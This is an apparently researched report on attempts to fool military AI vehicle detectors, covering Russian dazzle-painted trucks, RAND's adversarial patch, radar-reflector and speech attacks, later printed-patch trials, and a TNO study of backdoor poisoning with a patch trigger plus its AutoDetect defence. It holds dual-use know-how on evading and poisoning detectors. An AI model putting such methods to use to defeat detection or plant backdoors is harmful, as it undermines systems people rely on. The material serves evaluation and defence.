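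RFE/RL reports that Russia also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Unlike the tyres, which are meant to hide real bombers from the software, the outlines are meant to make it detect targets that aren't there. A flat outline has no height or engine heat, so it should work best against a weapon that uses a single ordinary camera from above.

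In late May 2026, pictures began to spread on social media of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with broad white stripes painted over their dark green bodywork and wheels. Other trucks had a swirling, leaf-like pattern, which RFE/RL suggested might be the next step in the contest. But Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, only days after the first pictures surfaced. That left very little time for Ukraine to retrain its software and for Russia to respond, so the swirls may be another unit's version of the same trick.

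Writers call the pattern dazzle paint, after the geometric schemes that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Wilkinson wanted to make it hard for submarine officers to judge the range and course of a visible ship. The truck painters apparently want to stop the software from detecting the truck at all.

### Why an unfamiliar surface can hide a truck

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. For Russian vehicles, useful cues would include forest green paint and the letter Z. The detector turns such cues into a confidence score and draws a box around an object only if the score passes a threshold.

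Suppose a much simplified detector adds up its evidence for "truck" into a total s and converts it to a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Green paint adds 1.5, the boxy outline adds 1.5 and the dark round wheels add 1.0. The model subtracts 2.0 because most patches of road contain no truck. The total is 2.0 and the confidence is 0.88. If painted stripes remove the contributions of the paint and wheels, the total falls to −0.5 and the confidence to 0.38. If the detection threshold is 0.5, the detector draws no box around the truck, even though it is in plain view.

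This is distribution shift that the enemy has caused on purpose. The painters need to know only that the training images probably contained few striped trucks. Computing an adversarial patch requires a model, and nothing published suggests that the painters had one. Without a model, they also can't predict how much a given pattern will lower the detector's score, if at all, and the score might hardly change if the detector relies mostly on outline.

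Russia could move on to computed patterns if it recovered the software. Volunteers who train Russian drone operators have taken a downed Hornet apart and written a 100-page report on its components, including its Qualcomm processors. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to prevent copying, but whether the Hornet's software is encrypted is not public.

Even a successful paint job may only delay recognition. CSIS gives the average recognition range of Ukrainian systems in combat as one kilometre, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. At its reported attack speed of 200 kilometres an hour, the Hornet would cover one kilometre in 18 seconds and 300 metres in just over five. If stripes cut the range back to 300 metres, that might save a truck on a side road, but a drone flying along the truck's own road would still come close enough to recognise it.

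### The evidence of an effect

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much tyres or paint reduce hits by real drones. The evidence consists of expert reasoning, claims from the two armies and a few strikes that can be interpreted in more than one way.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She called it a "classic unclassified example". She was well placed to know how such models behave, but she gave no test results and didn't say that tyres had saved any aircraft. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of what the tyres were for, but it doesn't show that they worked.

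Strikes on Tu-22M3 bombers at the Olenya air base show that tyres are not reliable protection. Oleniak reports in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that, according to the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, every Tu-22M3 at the base was under tyres. Defense Express concluded that Ukrainian drones can recognise covered aircraft, but the strikes do not establish this, because a drone can also fly to a parked bomber's coordinates without recognising anything. There were also no uncovered Tu-22M3s at the base to compare with the covered ones.

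On the trucks, De Cubber expects unfamiliar patterns to affect a detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) repeats his remarks, so it is not a second opinion. Both men are reasoning from how detectors work in general, and neither reports having tested a striped truck against the Hornet's software.

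Ukrainian officers say the paint is useless. *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a drone regiment commander, as saying that his units would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gave no figures, and he would have had good reason to say the same even if the paint were working. The Azov officer said on 9 June that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but the stripes had first appeared only about two weeks earlier.

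The sensor matters as much as the pattern. Newdick notes that infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, may not register the stripes that disrupt recognition in ordinary camera images. A warm engine still shows up in infrared under white paint. The Storm Shadow cruise missile has a thermal seeker, and some experts thought the tyres were meant to reduce the bombers' heat signature. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a short comment from the British defence institute, says the effect depends on how a drone combines the two kinds of camera and on whether the paint itself lowers the thermal signature. Reports on the Hornet mention two cameras but don't say whether either is thermal.

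A human pilot can see a striped truck more easily than a green one, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a drone's camera. This somewhat understates what the paint could do. A pilot with one drone will notice a zebra-striped truck, but a pilot with five has to rely on the red squares. If the squares stop appearing, the unit must either have more people watch screens or accept that trucks will get past. Ukraine could then lose some of the labour that AI had saved, even if every striped truck remained visible to anyone who looked.

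Counting strike videos won't show whether the stripes work, because units post their hits and a truck that the software overlooked leaves no video to post. Open-source analysts had located around 150 strikes on Russian vehicles between early May and some point in June, according to NDTV, but that count has the same gap. A useful test would have people mark every truck in recordings of whole patrols, then compare how often the detector flagged striped and plain ones at the same distance. If the detector flags 80 percent of plain trucks and 60 percent of striped ones, about 80 sightings of each would usually be enough to show a statistically significant difference. Ukrainian units may well have this data, but they have good reason to keep it from the Russians.

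### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain its detector on thousands of images of painted vehicles, Russia would change the paint, and the cycle would repeat. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL, without giving specifics, that both sides were continuously adjusting, with Russian forces testing new camouflage and Ukraine adapting to it.

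No one has published how much work each round of repainting and retraining takes, but a rough guess shows that the work grows differently for each side. Labelling 3,000 images at a minute each takes 50 hours. Somebody must then train the model, test it and load it onto the drones, but the same model can be used on all of them. If two soldiers need two hours to paint a truck, 500 trucks take 2,000 hours of work, and each new pattern takes as much again. However, soldiers who can paint a truck are easier to find than machine learning engineers. Moore worried that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on such a problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

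Retraining also takes time. Until the new model is ready, people have to find the striped trucks themselves, and their recordings supply the images for retraining. Ukraine collected the equivalent of 228 years of drone video in 2024, Litnarovych reports, but all of it predates the stripes. The small models that Ukrainian firms prefer shorten the delay, because developers can retrain them quickly on small datasets.

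Simulation could shorten the wait further. Developers can cover a digital model of a truck with any pattern, and the simulation records the truck's position, so nobody has to label the images. Training on thousands of random patterns would force the detector to rely on features that paint doesn't change, such as the truck's proportions. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. He also points to a simpler answer. Developers could train the drone to look for the stripes, which would make the trucks easier to find because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

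It is unclear whether the paint changed again after July. Russia has also been developing recognition software. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She also reports that Russia has sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine in daylight, although they are more effective at night. Analysts think Russia is flying them in daylight to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, Ukraine will soon have reason to disguise its own vehicles.

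### Broad recognition and civilian traffic

A detector that recognises military trucks under any paint may also mistake civilian trucks for military ones, because it has to ignore colour, one of the cues that separate military vehicles from civilian ones. De Cubber gives the example of a developer who trains a model on military buses and does not want it to classify school buses as military.

Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass in a day, 100 of them military, and a strict detector flags 80 percent of the military vehicles and 1 percent of the civilian ones. That gives 80 correct flags and 9 false ones. Suppose the developers then loosen the detector to catch painted trucks, and it flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the civilian ones, which gives 90 correct flags and 45 false ones. The detector now finds 10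 more military vehicles but wrongly flags 36 more civilian ones, so a third of all its flags are false.

Lowering the threshold on an existing model has the same kind of effect. Better training could improve both rates, and a thermal camera might help to find painted trucks, but heat doesn't distinguish an army KAMAZ from a builder's. A picture may not show whether a fuel tanker, one of the campaign's main targets, is supplying an army or a filling station, because that depends on where it is going. The Azov officer said that crews learn from intelligence which vehicles and cargoes to look for. That information would help a pilot more than a detector.

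The remaining safeguard is the pilot who confirms the target. This safeguard is weakest when one pilot supervises several drones and has grown used to the red squares being correct, and it is missing if a drone selects a target after losing its link. On 2 December 2026 the Russian official Rodion Miroshnik alleged that Ukraine was using Hornets on a large scale to hunt civilian vehicles, according to RT's Russian-language site. Miroshnik speaks for one side in the war, and his allegation is not evidence. Even if a strike on a civilian truck were confirmed, outsiders could not tell whether the detector had mislabelled the truck or a person had chosen it unless Ukraine released the drone's recording and the pilot's commands.

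## The RAND field test: how well printed patterns hide a vehicle

The Russians who painted stripes on their trucks apparently had no copy of the software they wanted to fool. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit institute, examined what an enemy could achieve with a copy. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. The detectors they used are now dated, but the study remains central to the debate, partly because most later teams have tested their patterns on scale models or in simulation rather than on a full-size vehicle.

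### The scenario

The Americans ("Blue") are looking for a valuable enemy object, and the enemy ("Red") wants to keep it hidden. Blue collects far more camera pictures, radar images and intercepted communications than its people can review. A model therefore examines each stream, and a fusion system combines the detections. People look only at what the system flags, so they won't see the object if none of the models detects it.

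Red could also swamp the reviewers with decoys, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work. They ruled out tampering with pictures after they are taken, because Red would need access to Blue's network and could do much more harm with that access than altering pixels. In the scenario, Red has to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle or the sound of a voice on the radio.

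### What the attacker needs to know

The first experiment was entirely digital. The team trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73 percent of clean pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly. When the attacker, called Red, lacked the training data, it gathered its own, and when it didn't know the classifier's architecture, it guessed wrong. Red then computed the attack on the substitute model it had built.

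| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither training data nor architecture (black-box) | 18% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |

Even the black-box attack cut Blue's accuracy to 18 percent. Random guessing would score 10 percent, so the attack removed nearly nine-tenths of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Knowing nothing about Blue's classifier made Red's attack only 10 points less effective. When the team blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different camera, Blue's accuracy under the black-box attack rose only to 20 percent.

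These results may overstate what an attacker could do in practice. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so uniform. A substitute for a classified detector might resemble the original much less. This attack also altered every pixel, which a printed patch can't do.

### The Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the field trial. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and the team fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used model, trained further on satellite images,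 aerial pictures of cars, or drone footage of a Humvee. The team had full access to all the detectors when it computed the patches.

Before filming, the team pasted the patches into test images and measured the detector's mean average precision. A detector that accepts boxes with lower confidence scores finds more of the real objects but usually accepts more false boxes too. Average precision is therefore the share of accepted boxes that are correct, averaged over the range from finding few of the objects to finding them all. Mean average precision averages that figure across object classes, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

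With the larger patches, mean average precision fell to 2 percent or less for all three detectors. The aircraft-picture model dropped from 45 percent to zero, although a random pattern of the same size was enough to lower it to 27 percent. The satellite model's drop was small because it had scored only 5 percent on clean images.

Mean average precision can fall sharply even when a patch fails to hide vehicles. For the Humvee model, it fell from 71 to 2 percent, but average recall, roughly the share of real vehicles the model found, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. The patch produced many false boxes, but the model still detected most of the Humvees. In the digital test, the patches therefore confused the detectors almost completely, but convincingly hid vehicles only from the aircraft-picture model, whose recall fell from 62 to 1 percent.

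The patches did very little outdoors. Zhang and colleagues report that, from a height of about 100 feet, the patches caused the detectors to register the Jeep as two objects, and that above this height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both accounts can be true, because a detector that draws two boxes on one Jeep has made a mistake but still leads an analyst to the Jeep. Neither account gives detection rates with and without the patches.

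Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns still set off false detections, so the printing itself had not ruined them. The patterns most likely failed because of their scale. Each pixel in the satellite training images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a pattern 48 metres across. The team printed it 1.2 metres across, about 40 times too small. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled its effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggested that Red might need patterns the size of football fields.

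Distance adds to the problem. If the drone's camera had an 84-degree field of view, typical of small drones, a 1.2-metre patch would span about 43 pixels of the video at 100 feet and only 11 at 400 feet. Most of the detail in the computer-generated pattern would be lost.

The trial is weaker evidence against patches than its conclusion suggests. An attacker would compute the pattern for the panel it would cover, but the team allowed for changes of size in only one of its patches. The attack method was also a poor choice for hiding a Jeep, because it works by attracting false boxes to the patch and away from other objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a patch on the vehicle to be hidden makes no practical sense, and say they did so because it was convenient for filming. The trial does show that a capable team with full access to the models could not simply print a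 digital attack and expect it to work.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would fail against video. Suppose a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames per second

or once every 3.3 seconds on average. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in that time, so tracking software could join the detections into a route.

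According to an endnote, this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that whether the detector finds the vehicle in one frame doesn't affect its chance of finding it in the next. That is doubtful, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same pattern from almost the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the other. The long-run average stays at 0.3 detections per second, but the detections may come in bursts with long gaps between them.

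The difference matters a great deal for a short pass. Take a drone that films the vehicle for 10 seconds, or 300 frames:

- If every frame is independent, the chance that the detector never finds the vehicle is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.
- If the frames within each second succeed or fail together, there are only 10 independent chances, and the figure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.
- If all 300 frames succeed or fail together, it is 99 percent.

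The average is three detections per pass in every case, but in the last case it comes from one pass in a hundred, in which the detector finds the vehicle in all 300 frames.

Real footage lies somewhere in between. A drone that circles the vehicle or changes height gets more independent looks than one that hovers. The calculation is a good reason to keep the drone moving, but it doesn't show that video alone defeats patches.

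### Radar reflectors and disguised voices

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, but reading its images takes special training, so the task is tempting to automate with AI. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They then simulated corner reflectors, cheap three-faced metal objects that reflect radar pulses back and appear as bright spots.

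The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 percent on ordinary images to 32 percent on images with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with centred reflectors restored its score to 56 percent.

That recovery was from a single known arrangement of reflectors. Red could move them after Blue retrained, or use larger ones, which the team thought could obscure a whole scene. Blue would also see from the bright spots that somebody had put metal there, and might send a camera to look. The experiment was a simulation, so it doesn't establish how real reflectors would perform in the field.

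The third stream was intercepted speech. The team used a model that identifies the speaker in a recording, and it was right 82 percent of the time on clips of 100 Mandarin speakers. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds computed noise that listeners can't hear, lowered its accuracy to 70 percent. Plain static lowered it to 56 percent. Reducing the sampling rate by 10 percent, which listeners also didn't notice, lowered it to 32 percent.

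The cruder methods beat the Carlini-Wagner method, but the comparison was uneven because Carlini-Wagner targets software that turns speech into text, and the team was testing it on software that identifies speakers. Against speech-to-text software, it could make a model transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". That attack needed full knowledge of the model and failed when the audio was played into a microphone and sent by radio, although in one radio test even unaltered recordings arrived with too much static to transcribe. Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech were moving closer to practical use than patches were, because a newer black-box method called FAKEBOB had worked over the air in 70 to 100 percent of laboratory trials.

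### Trials since 2022

Several teams have since tried to make printed patterns work as well as digital ones. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes tests with printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars. A camera filmed the cars from about 40 metres up, and a drone from about 60. The detector was YOLOv3, an older model, and the attackers knew everything about it. The patches reduced the detector's confidence that it was seeing an object to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level.

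These heights are well above the 100 feet at which the Jeep patches stopped working, so the result seems to contradict RAND's, but it may not be new. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) gives nearly the same range for that earlier trial, a reduction of 25 to 85 percent. If the data are the same, they were available before RAND published its report.

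Lowering a detector's confidence doesn't always hide a car. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and draws a box around anything that scores above 0.5. If the score falls to 75 percent of normal, it is still 0.68 and the box stays. If it falls to 20 percent of normal, it is 0.18 and the box disappears. In the digital part of the study, the computed roof patch cut mean average precision from 56 to 6 percent, but a random patch cut it to 20 percent, so much of the damage came from covering part of the car.

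Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, controlled for this effect. They computed two roof decals, each 2 metres wide, and tested them in a simulated city from heights of about 20 to 60 metres. One decal used only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and the other used a standard digital palette that the printer couldn't fully match. They had full knowledge of one of the four detectors and relied on transfer for the other three. For comparison, they put an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles.

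The computed decals barely outperformed the ordinary one. In the best case, against the detector YOLOv8n, the decal with the digital palette hid 6.3 percent of the vehicles that the detector had found before, 2.6 points more than the ordinary decal's 3.7 percent. The printable decal beat the ordinary one by only about half a point. Against the detector that the attackers knew completely, neither computed decal beat the ordinary one by more than 1.9 points.

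The same decals worked far better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Against one of these, the printable decal succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary decal, although the attackers had no access to the model. But on a box truck, the computed decals enlarged the area that a model recognised as vehicle, apparently because anything on the bare roof made the truck look more like a vehicle.

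Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed decals on die-cast model cars, and none of the decals worked. Their 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true success rate was 13.3 percent, which corresponds to zero successes in 21 attempts. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, which is below that bound, so the physical test was too small to contradict it. The simulated results come from only three test vehicles, and the team calculated its error margins by vehicle because repeated pictures of one vehicle aren't independent. RAND's 3.3-second figure doesn't account for this dependence.

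A pattern for clothing has come closest to solving the scale problem. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their pattern on people shown at several sizes. In digital tests against Faster R-CNN, a detector whose workings they knew completely, its success rate rose from 59 to 93 percent. Against seven other detectors, it ranged from 40 to 96 percent. The team also filmed a person wearing the printed clothes from a drone and reported that the effect held up, but gave no altitude. In training, the simulated camera looked down at an angle of only 2 to 18 degrees, which is closer to the view from a low drone approaching from the side than from a high one looking straight down. A pattern that works on a person also may not work on a truck.

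Some of the highest scores come from the smallest tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success for an 18-centimetre model car in front of a projected aerial photograph, based on a small number of pictures. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars. Scale models can reproduce how large a vehicle appears in a picture, but not dust, desert glare or the vibration of a drone.

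These trials change RAND's conclusion less than a reader might expect from their headline numbers. They make it plausible that a well-designed pattern can reduce a known detector's performance at 40 or 60 metres, but none shows a full-size vehicle staying hidden from an unfamiliar detector for a whole pass. RAND's doubts about patches seen from high altitude still look right, but whether patches work against small, low-flying drones is still unclear.

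### Cheaper ways to hide or to break in

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch attack matters only if no easier method would work as well. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could put a sticker on the sign, but could also cover it with a plastic sheet. Similarly, a net or a shed hides a vehicle from people as well as from software, and the vehicle's owner doesn't need to know which detector the enemy uses.

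Ordinary hacking is another alternative to printed patterns. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks if the attacker can get in. In one of their examples, from late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, and it copied files from the computers that installed it. In another, from early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. An intruder could make a military detector slow or unreliable without computing gradients.

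Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, goes further and argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability. An enemy can jam or blind the sensors, steal the model, cut the data links or bomb the data centre. Her study draws on interviews and an expert workshop, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement. It also concerns whole military networks, while a truck driver near the front can paint a truck but has no way to hack a drone's manufacturer.

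There are two main replies to the sceptics. The first is that these attacks are getting easier. Computing power was never the main obstacle, since Hartnett and colleagues made their patches on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. The harder parts are testing the pattern outdoors and getting hold of the detector or something close to it, which captured drones may help with. The second is that the war has weakened RAND's claim that a mobile vehicle can't carry such a pattern in its camouflage paint. Russian crews have painted whole trucks, which give them a much larger surface to work with than a 4-foot square.

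The other reply is that drones now fly low, but this helps a printed pattern less than it seems to. At the Hornet's reported attack speed of 200 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 100 feet in about half a second. By then it has usually locked on to its target, and a bold pattern might even make the target easier to follow. To save the truck, the pattern must work while the drone is still searching, which for Ukrainian systems means from several hundred metres away. A pattern is more likely to work against a slower drone that searches from 20 to 60 metres up.

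Computed patterns could have one advantage over nets, because a vehicle can use them while driving. They might also attract less attention than stripes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns built from a fixed set of camouflage colours, which a person could mistake for normal military paint. It explicitly does not claim that these patterns work outdoors.

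No direct comparison exists yet. A team could make one by filming the same truck plain, striped, under a net and in a computed pattern, and counting how often several detectors found it. The closest evidence so far is a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, in which the ordinary decal produced more than half of the best result against a detector. On that evidence, an army with limited time should buy nets and paint first.

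### Defences and what they cost

Retraining is the most direct defence, as the radar experiment showed, but the defender must first notice the attack. That is hard when the attack works by preventing detections, so people have to keep checking footage in which the software found nothing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing new software takes days to weeks and that it can then reach the field in hours, but that noticing the problem depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. They compare this with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that was quicker to recognise and replace a defeated device gained the advantage.

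Another defence needs fewer resources and relies on the fact that a pattern that works at one size will often fail at another. The defender enlarges and shrinks each image, runs a detector on every version and combines the outputs. Disagreement between the outputs can alert a person. Zhang and colleagues thought a patch was extremely unlikely to succeed at every scale. Yan and colleagues' results make that less certain, although the largest size in their training was only 1.5 times the smallest. Each additional version also takes computing time, which a small drone may not have to spare.

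Woo and Lee also suggest checking consistency over time. A truck doesn't vanish from the middle of an open road, so software that stores detections from earlier frames can keep tracking it or raise an alarm. This helps only if the detector found the truck at least once.

Sensor fusion makes the attacker's job harder because a printed pattern doesn't fool a radar, but how much harder depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each independently detect a target 80 percent of the time. A majority vote then finds it about 90 percent of the time. If a patch blinds the camera, the other two must both detect the target, and the rate drops to 64 percent. A rule that accepts a detection from any one sensor would still find it 96 percent of the time. But if each sensor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, that rule gives a false alarm 14 percent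 of the time when all three are working, compared with less than 1 percent for the majority vote.

Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, though they didn't test a fusion system themselves. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to detect her correctly. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier track each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a running model of every object and attaches new detections to it, even when the label changes. Such a system suits a headquarters with several sources better than a cheap attack drone with only cameras.

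Blue can also withhold information about its models, but this made little difference in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Keeping spare models to use if Red stole the first one made matters worse, because the team had to divide the training data between three models. Each scored only 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for the model trained on all the data. Secrecy probably matters more for a specialised military detector that is hard to imitate, but no published test measures how much.

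The defender could instead harden the model itself through adversarial training, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when this is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by hardening. If every attack beats the ordinary model, none beats the hardened one and all errors cost the same, hardening pays when

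z < A × p

For a company whose model is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks in 1 percent of cases, the loss must stay below 0.95 percentage points. They conclude that most companies shouldn't bother.

An army may face far more attacks. If the enemy puts computed patterns on 30 percent of its trucks, the same formula would justify losing up to 28.5 points of accuracy. But it assumes that every pattern works. If each one hides a truck only 2.6 percent of the time, the best net result against a detector in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the acceptable loss shrinks to

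0.95 × 0.30 × 0.026 = 0.0074

or about 0.7 points. On current evidence, giving up much accuracy to resist printed patches would be a bad bargain, unless a missed truck under a pattern costs far more than an ordinary mistake.

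## The TNO experiment: poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Paint and printed patterns work against a detector that is already trained. An opponent who can reach the training data may be able to plant a weakness earlier and exploit it when needed.

Armed forces rarely have the thousands of labelled pictures of enemy vehicles that a detector needs. Developers therefore often start with a model that someone else has trained on a large public collection, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of military images. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, write in *AutoDetect* (2025) that developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible.

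Outsiders can tamper with both the datasets and the models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images, for about $60. In guidance written partly for defence contractors, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners warn that anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic that a model learns from it.

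### The attack on MilCivVeh

The TNO team found no suitable public dataset of military vehicles, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

They then tried a modified version of BadDet, a 2022 attack that uses patched and relabelled images to plant a backdoor in an object detector, as BadNets did in a classifier. The false label was "military truck", so a successful attack would make the detector label a tank as a truck whenever the patch was in view. An opponent could then attach a printed copy of the patch to a tank or a building. To change the labels as well as the images, the attacker would have to publish the dataset, work for whoever labels it or break into the developers' storage.

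The team put a colourful square patch in the top-left corner of each poisoned image. They made the patch 20% transparent to imitate changes in light and make it slightly less obvious. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, in images of 320 by 320 pixels. They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10m, on these images.

The ranges below cover all nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects the detector finds, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

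| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10m | none | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10m | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10m | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10m | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the attack worked at most one time in ten. With 40 percent, it worked up to about half the time, but the detector became so much worse on clean images that ordinary testing would reveal a problem. Patch size made no consistent difference, so an attacker would have to find a good setting by trial and error.

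It is also doubtful that the patch had much effect. In many cases, the detectors mistook vehicles for trucks at least as frequently in clean images as in patched ones. If an attacker randomly selects 40 percent of the training images and relabels the tanks in them as trucks, even a model that ignores the patch would learn to confuse the two. A fairer measure of the backdoor would be the rate of this error on patched images minus the rate on the same images without the patch. From what Liezenga and colleagues describe, that difference would often be close to zero.

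The TNO researchers conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet, but they also suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused the errors. The evidence supports this suspicion more than the conclusion. Using wrong labels to degrade a detector is still an attack, but it is crude and easy to notice.

MilCivVeh is also a limited stand-in for military data. Most of its pictures show large vehicles photographed from the ground, whereas many military detectors process aerial images.

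### Finding the patches before training

AutoDetect, the team's defence, checks a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter code and then rebuilds the picture from it. The code can't hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild well only the kinds of picture it was trained on. A computed patch resembles almost nothing found in ordinary photographs, so the network rebuilds it badly.

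1. The autoencoder trains on clean everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images.
2. It rebuilds a small set of images that people have checked by hand, 99 in the case of MilCivVeh, and the software records the error at every pixel.
3. The software slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across each image and averages the error inside it. These windows are the "slices", and their averages show how much error is normal for a clean slice.
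4. For each image in the suspect dataset, the software finds the slice with the largest average error. It flags the image if that error is unusually high for a clean slice. The team suggests setting the cut-off at the 95th percentile or above.

The team compared methods by the chance that each gives a random poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, another public collection. PAD, a method built to locate and remove patches, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 on COCO. Methods from factory inspection did little better than guessing, probably because they are designed for nearly identical pictures of one product. TRACE scored 0.924 on COCO and 0.939 on VOC2007 in its developers' own tests, but it needs access to the trained model.

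AutoDetect almost completely misses small patches, scoring 0.503 on COCO for a 10-pixel patch. A patch of that size had the highest success rate against YOLOv10m at 30 percent poisoning, although Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a model. A picture of a banana was also harder to detect than a checkerboard, which has much stronger contrast.

Half the images in these tests were poisoned, but the share in a real dataset would probably be far smaller. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned and the method correctly classifies 95 percent of both the poisoned and the clean images, which is about its accuracy on VOC2007. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. Most of the flags would be false, but people would have to check only 590 images instead of 10,000. The five poisoned images it missed would be unlikely to matter if attacks need hundreds.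 The team didn't test this by removing the flagged images and retraining the detector. It also added all its patches digitally.

### Backdoors in a supplied model

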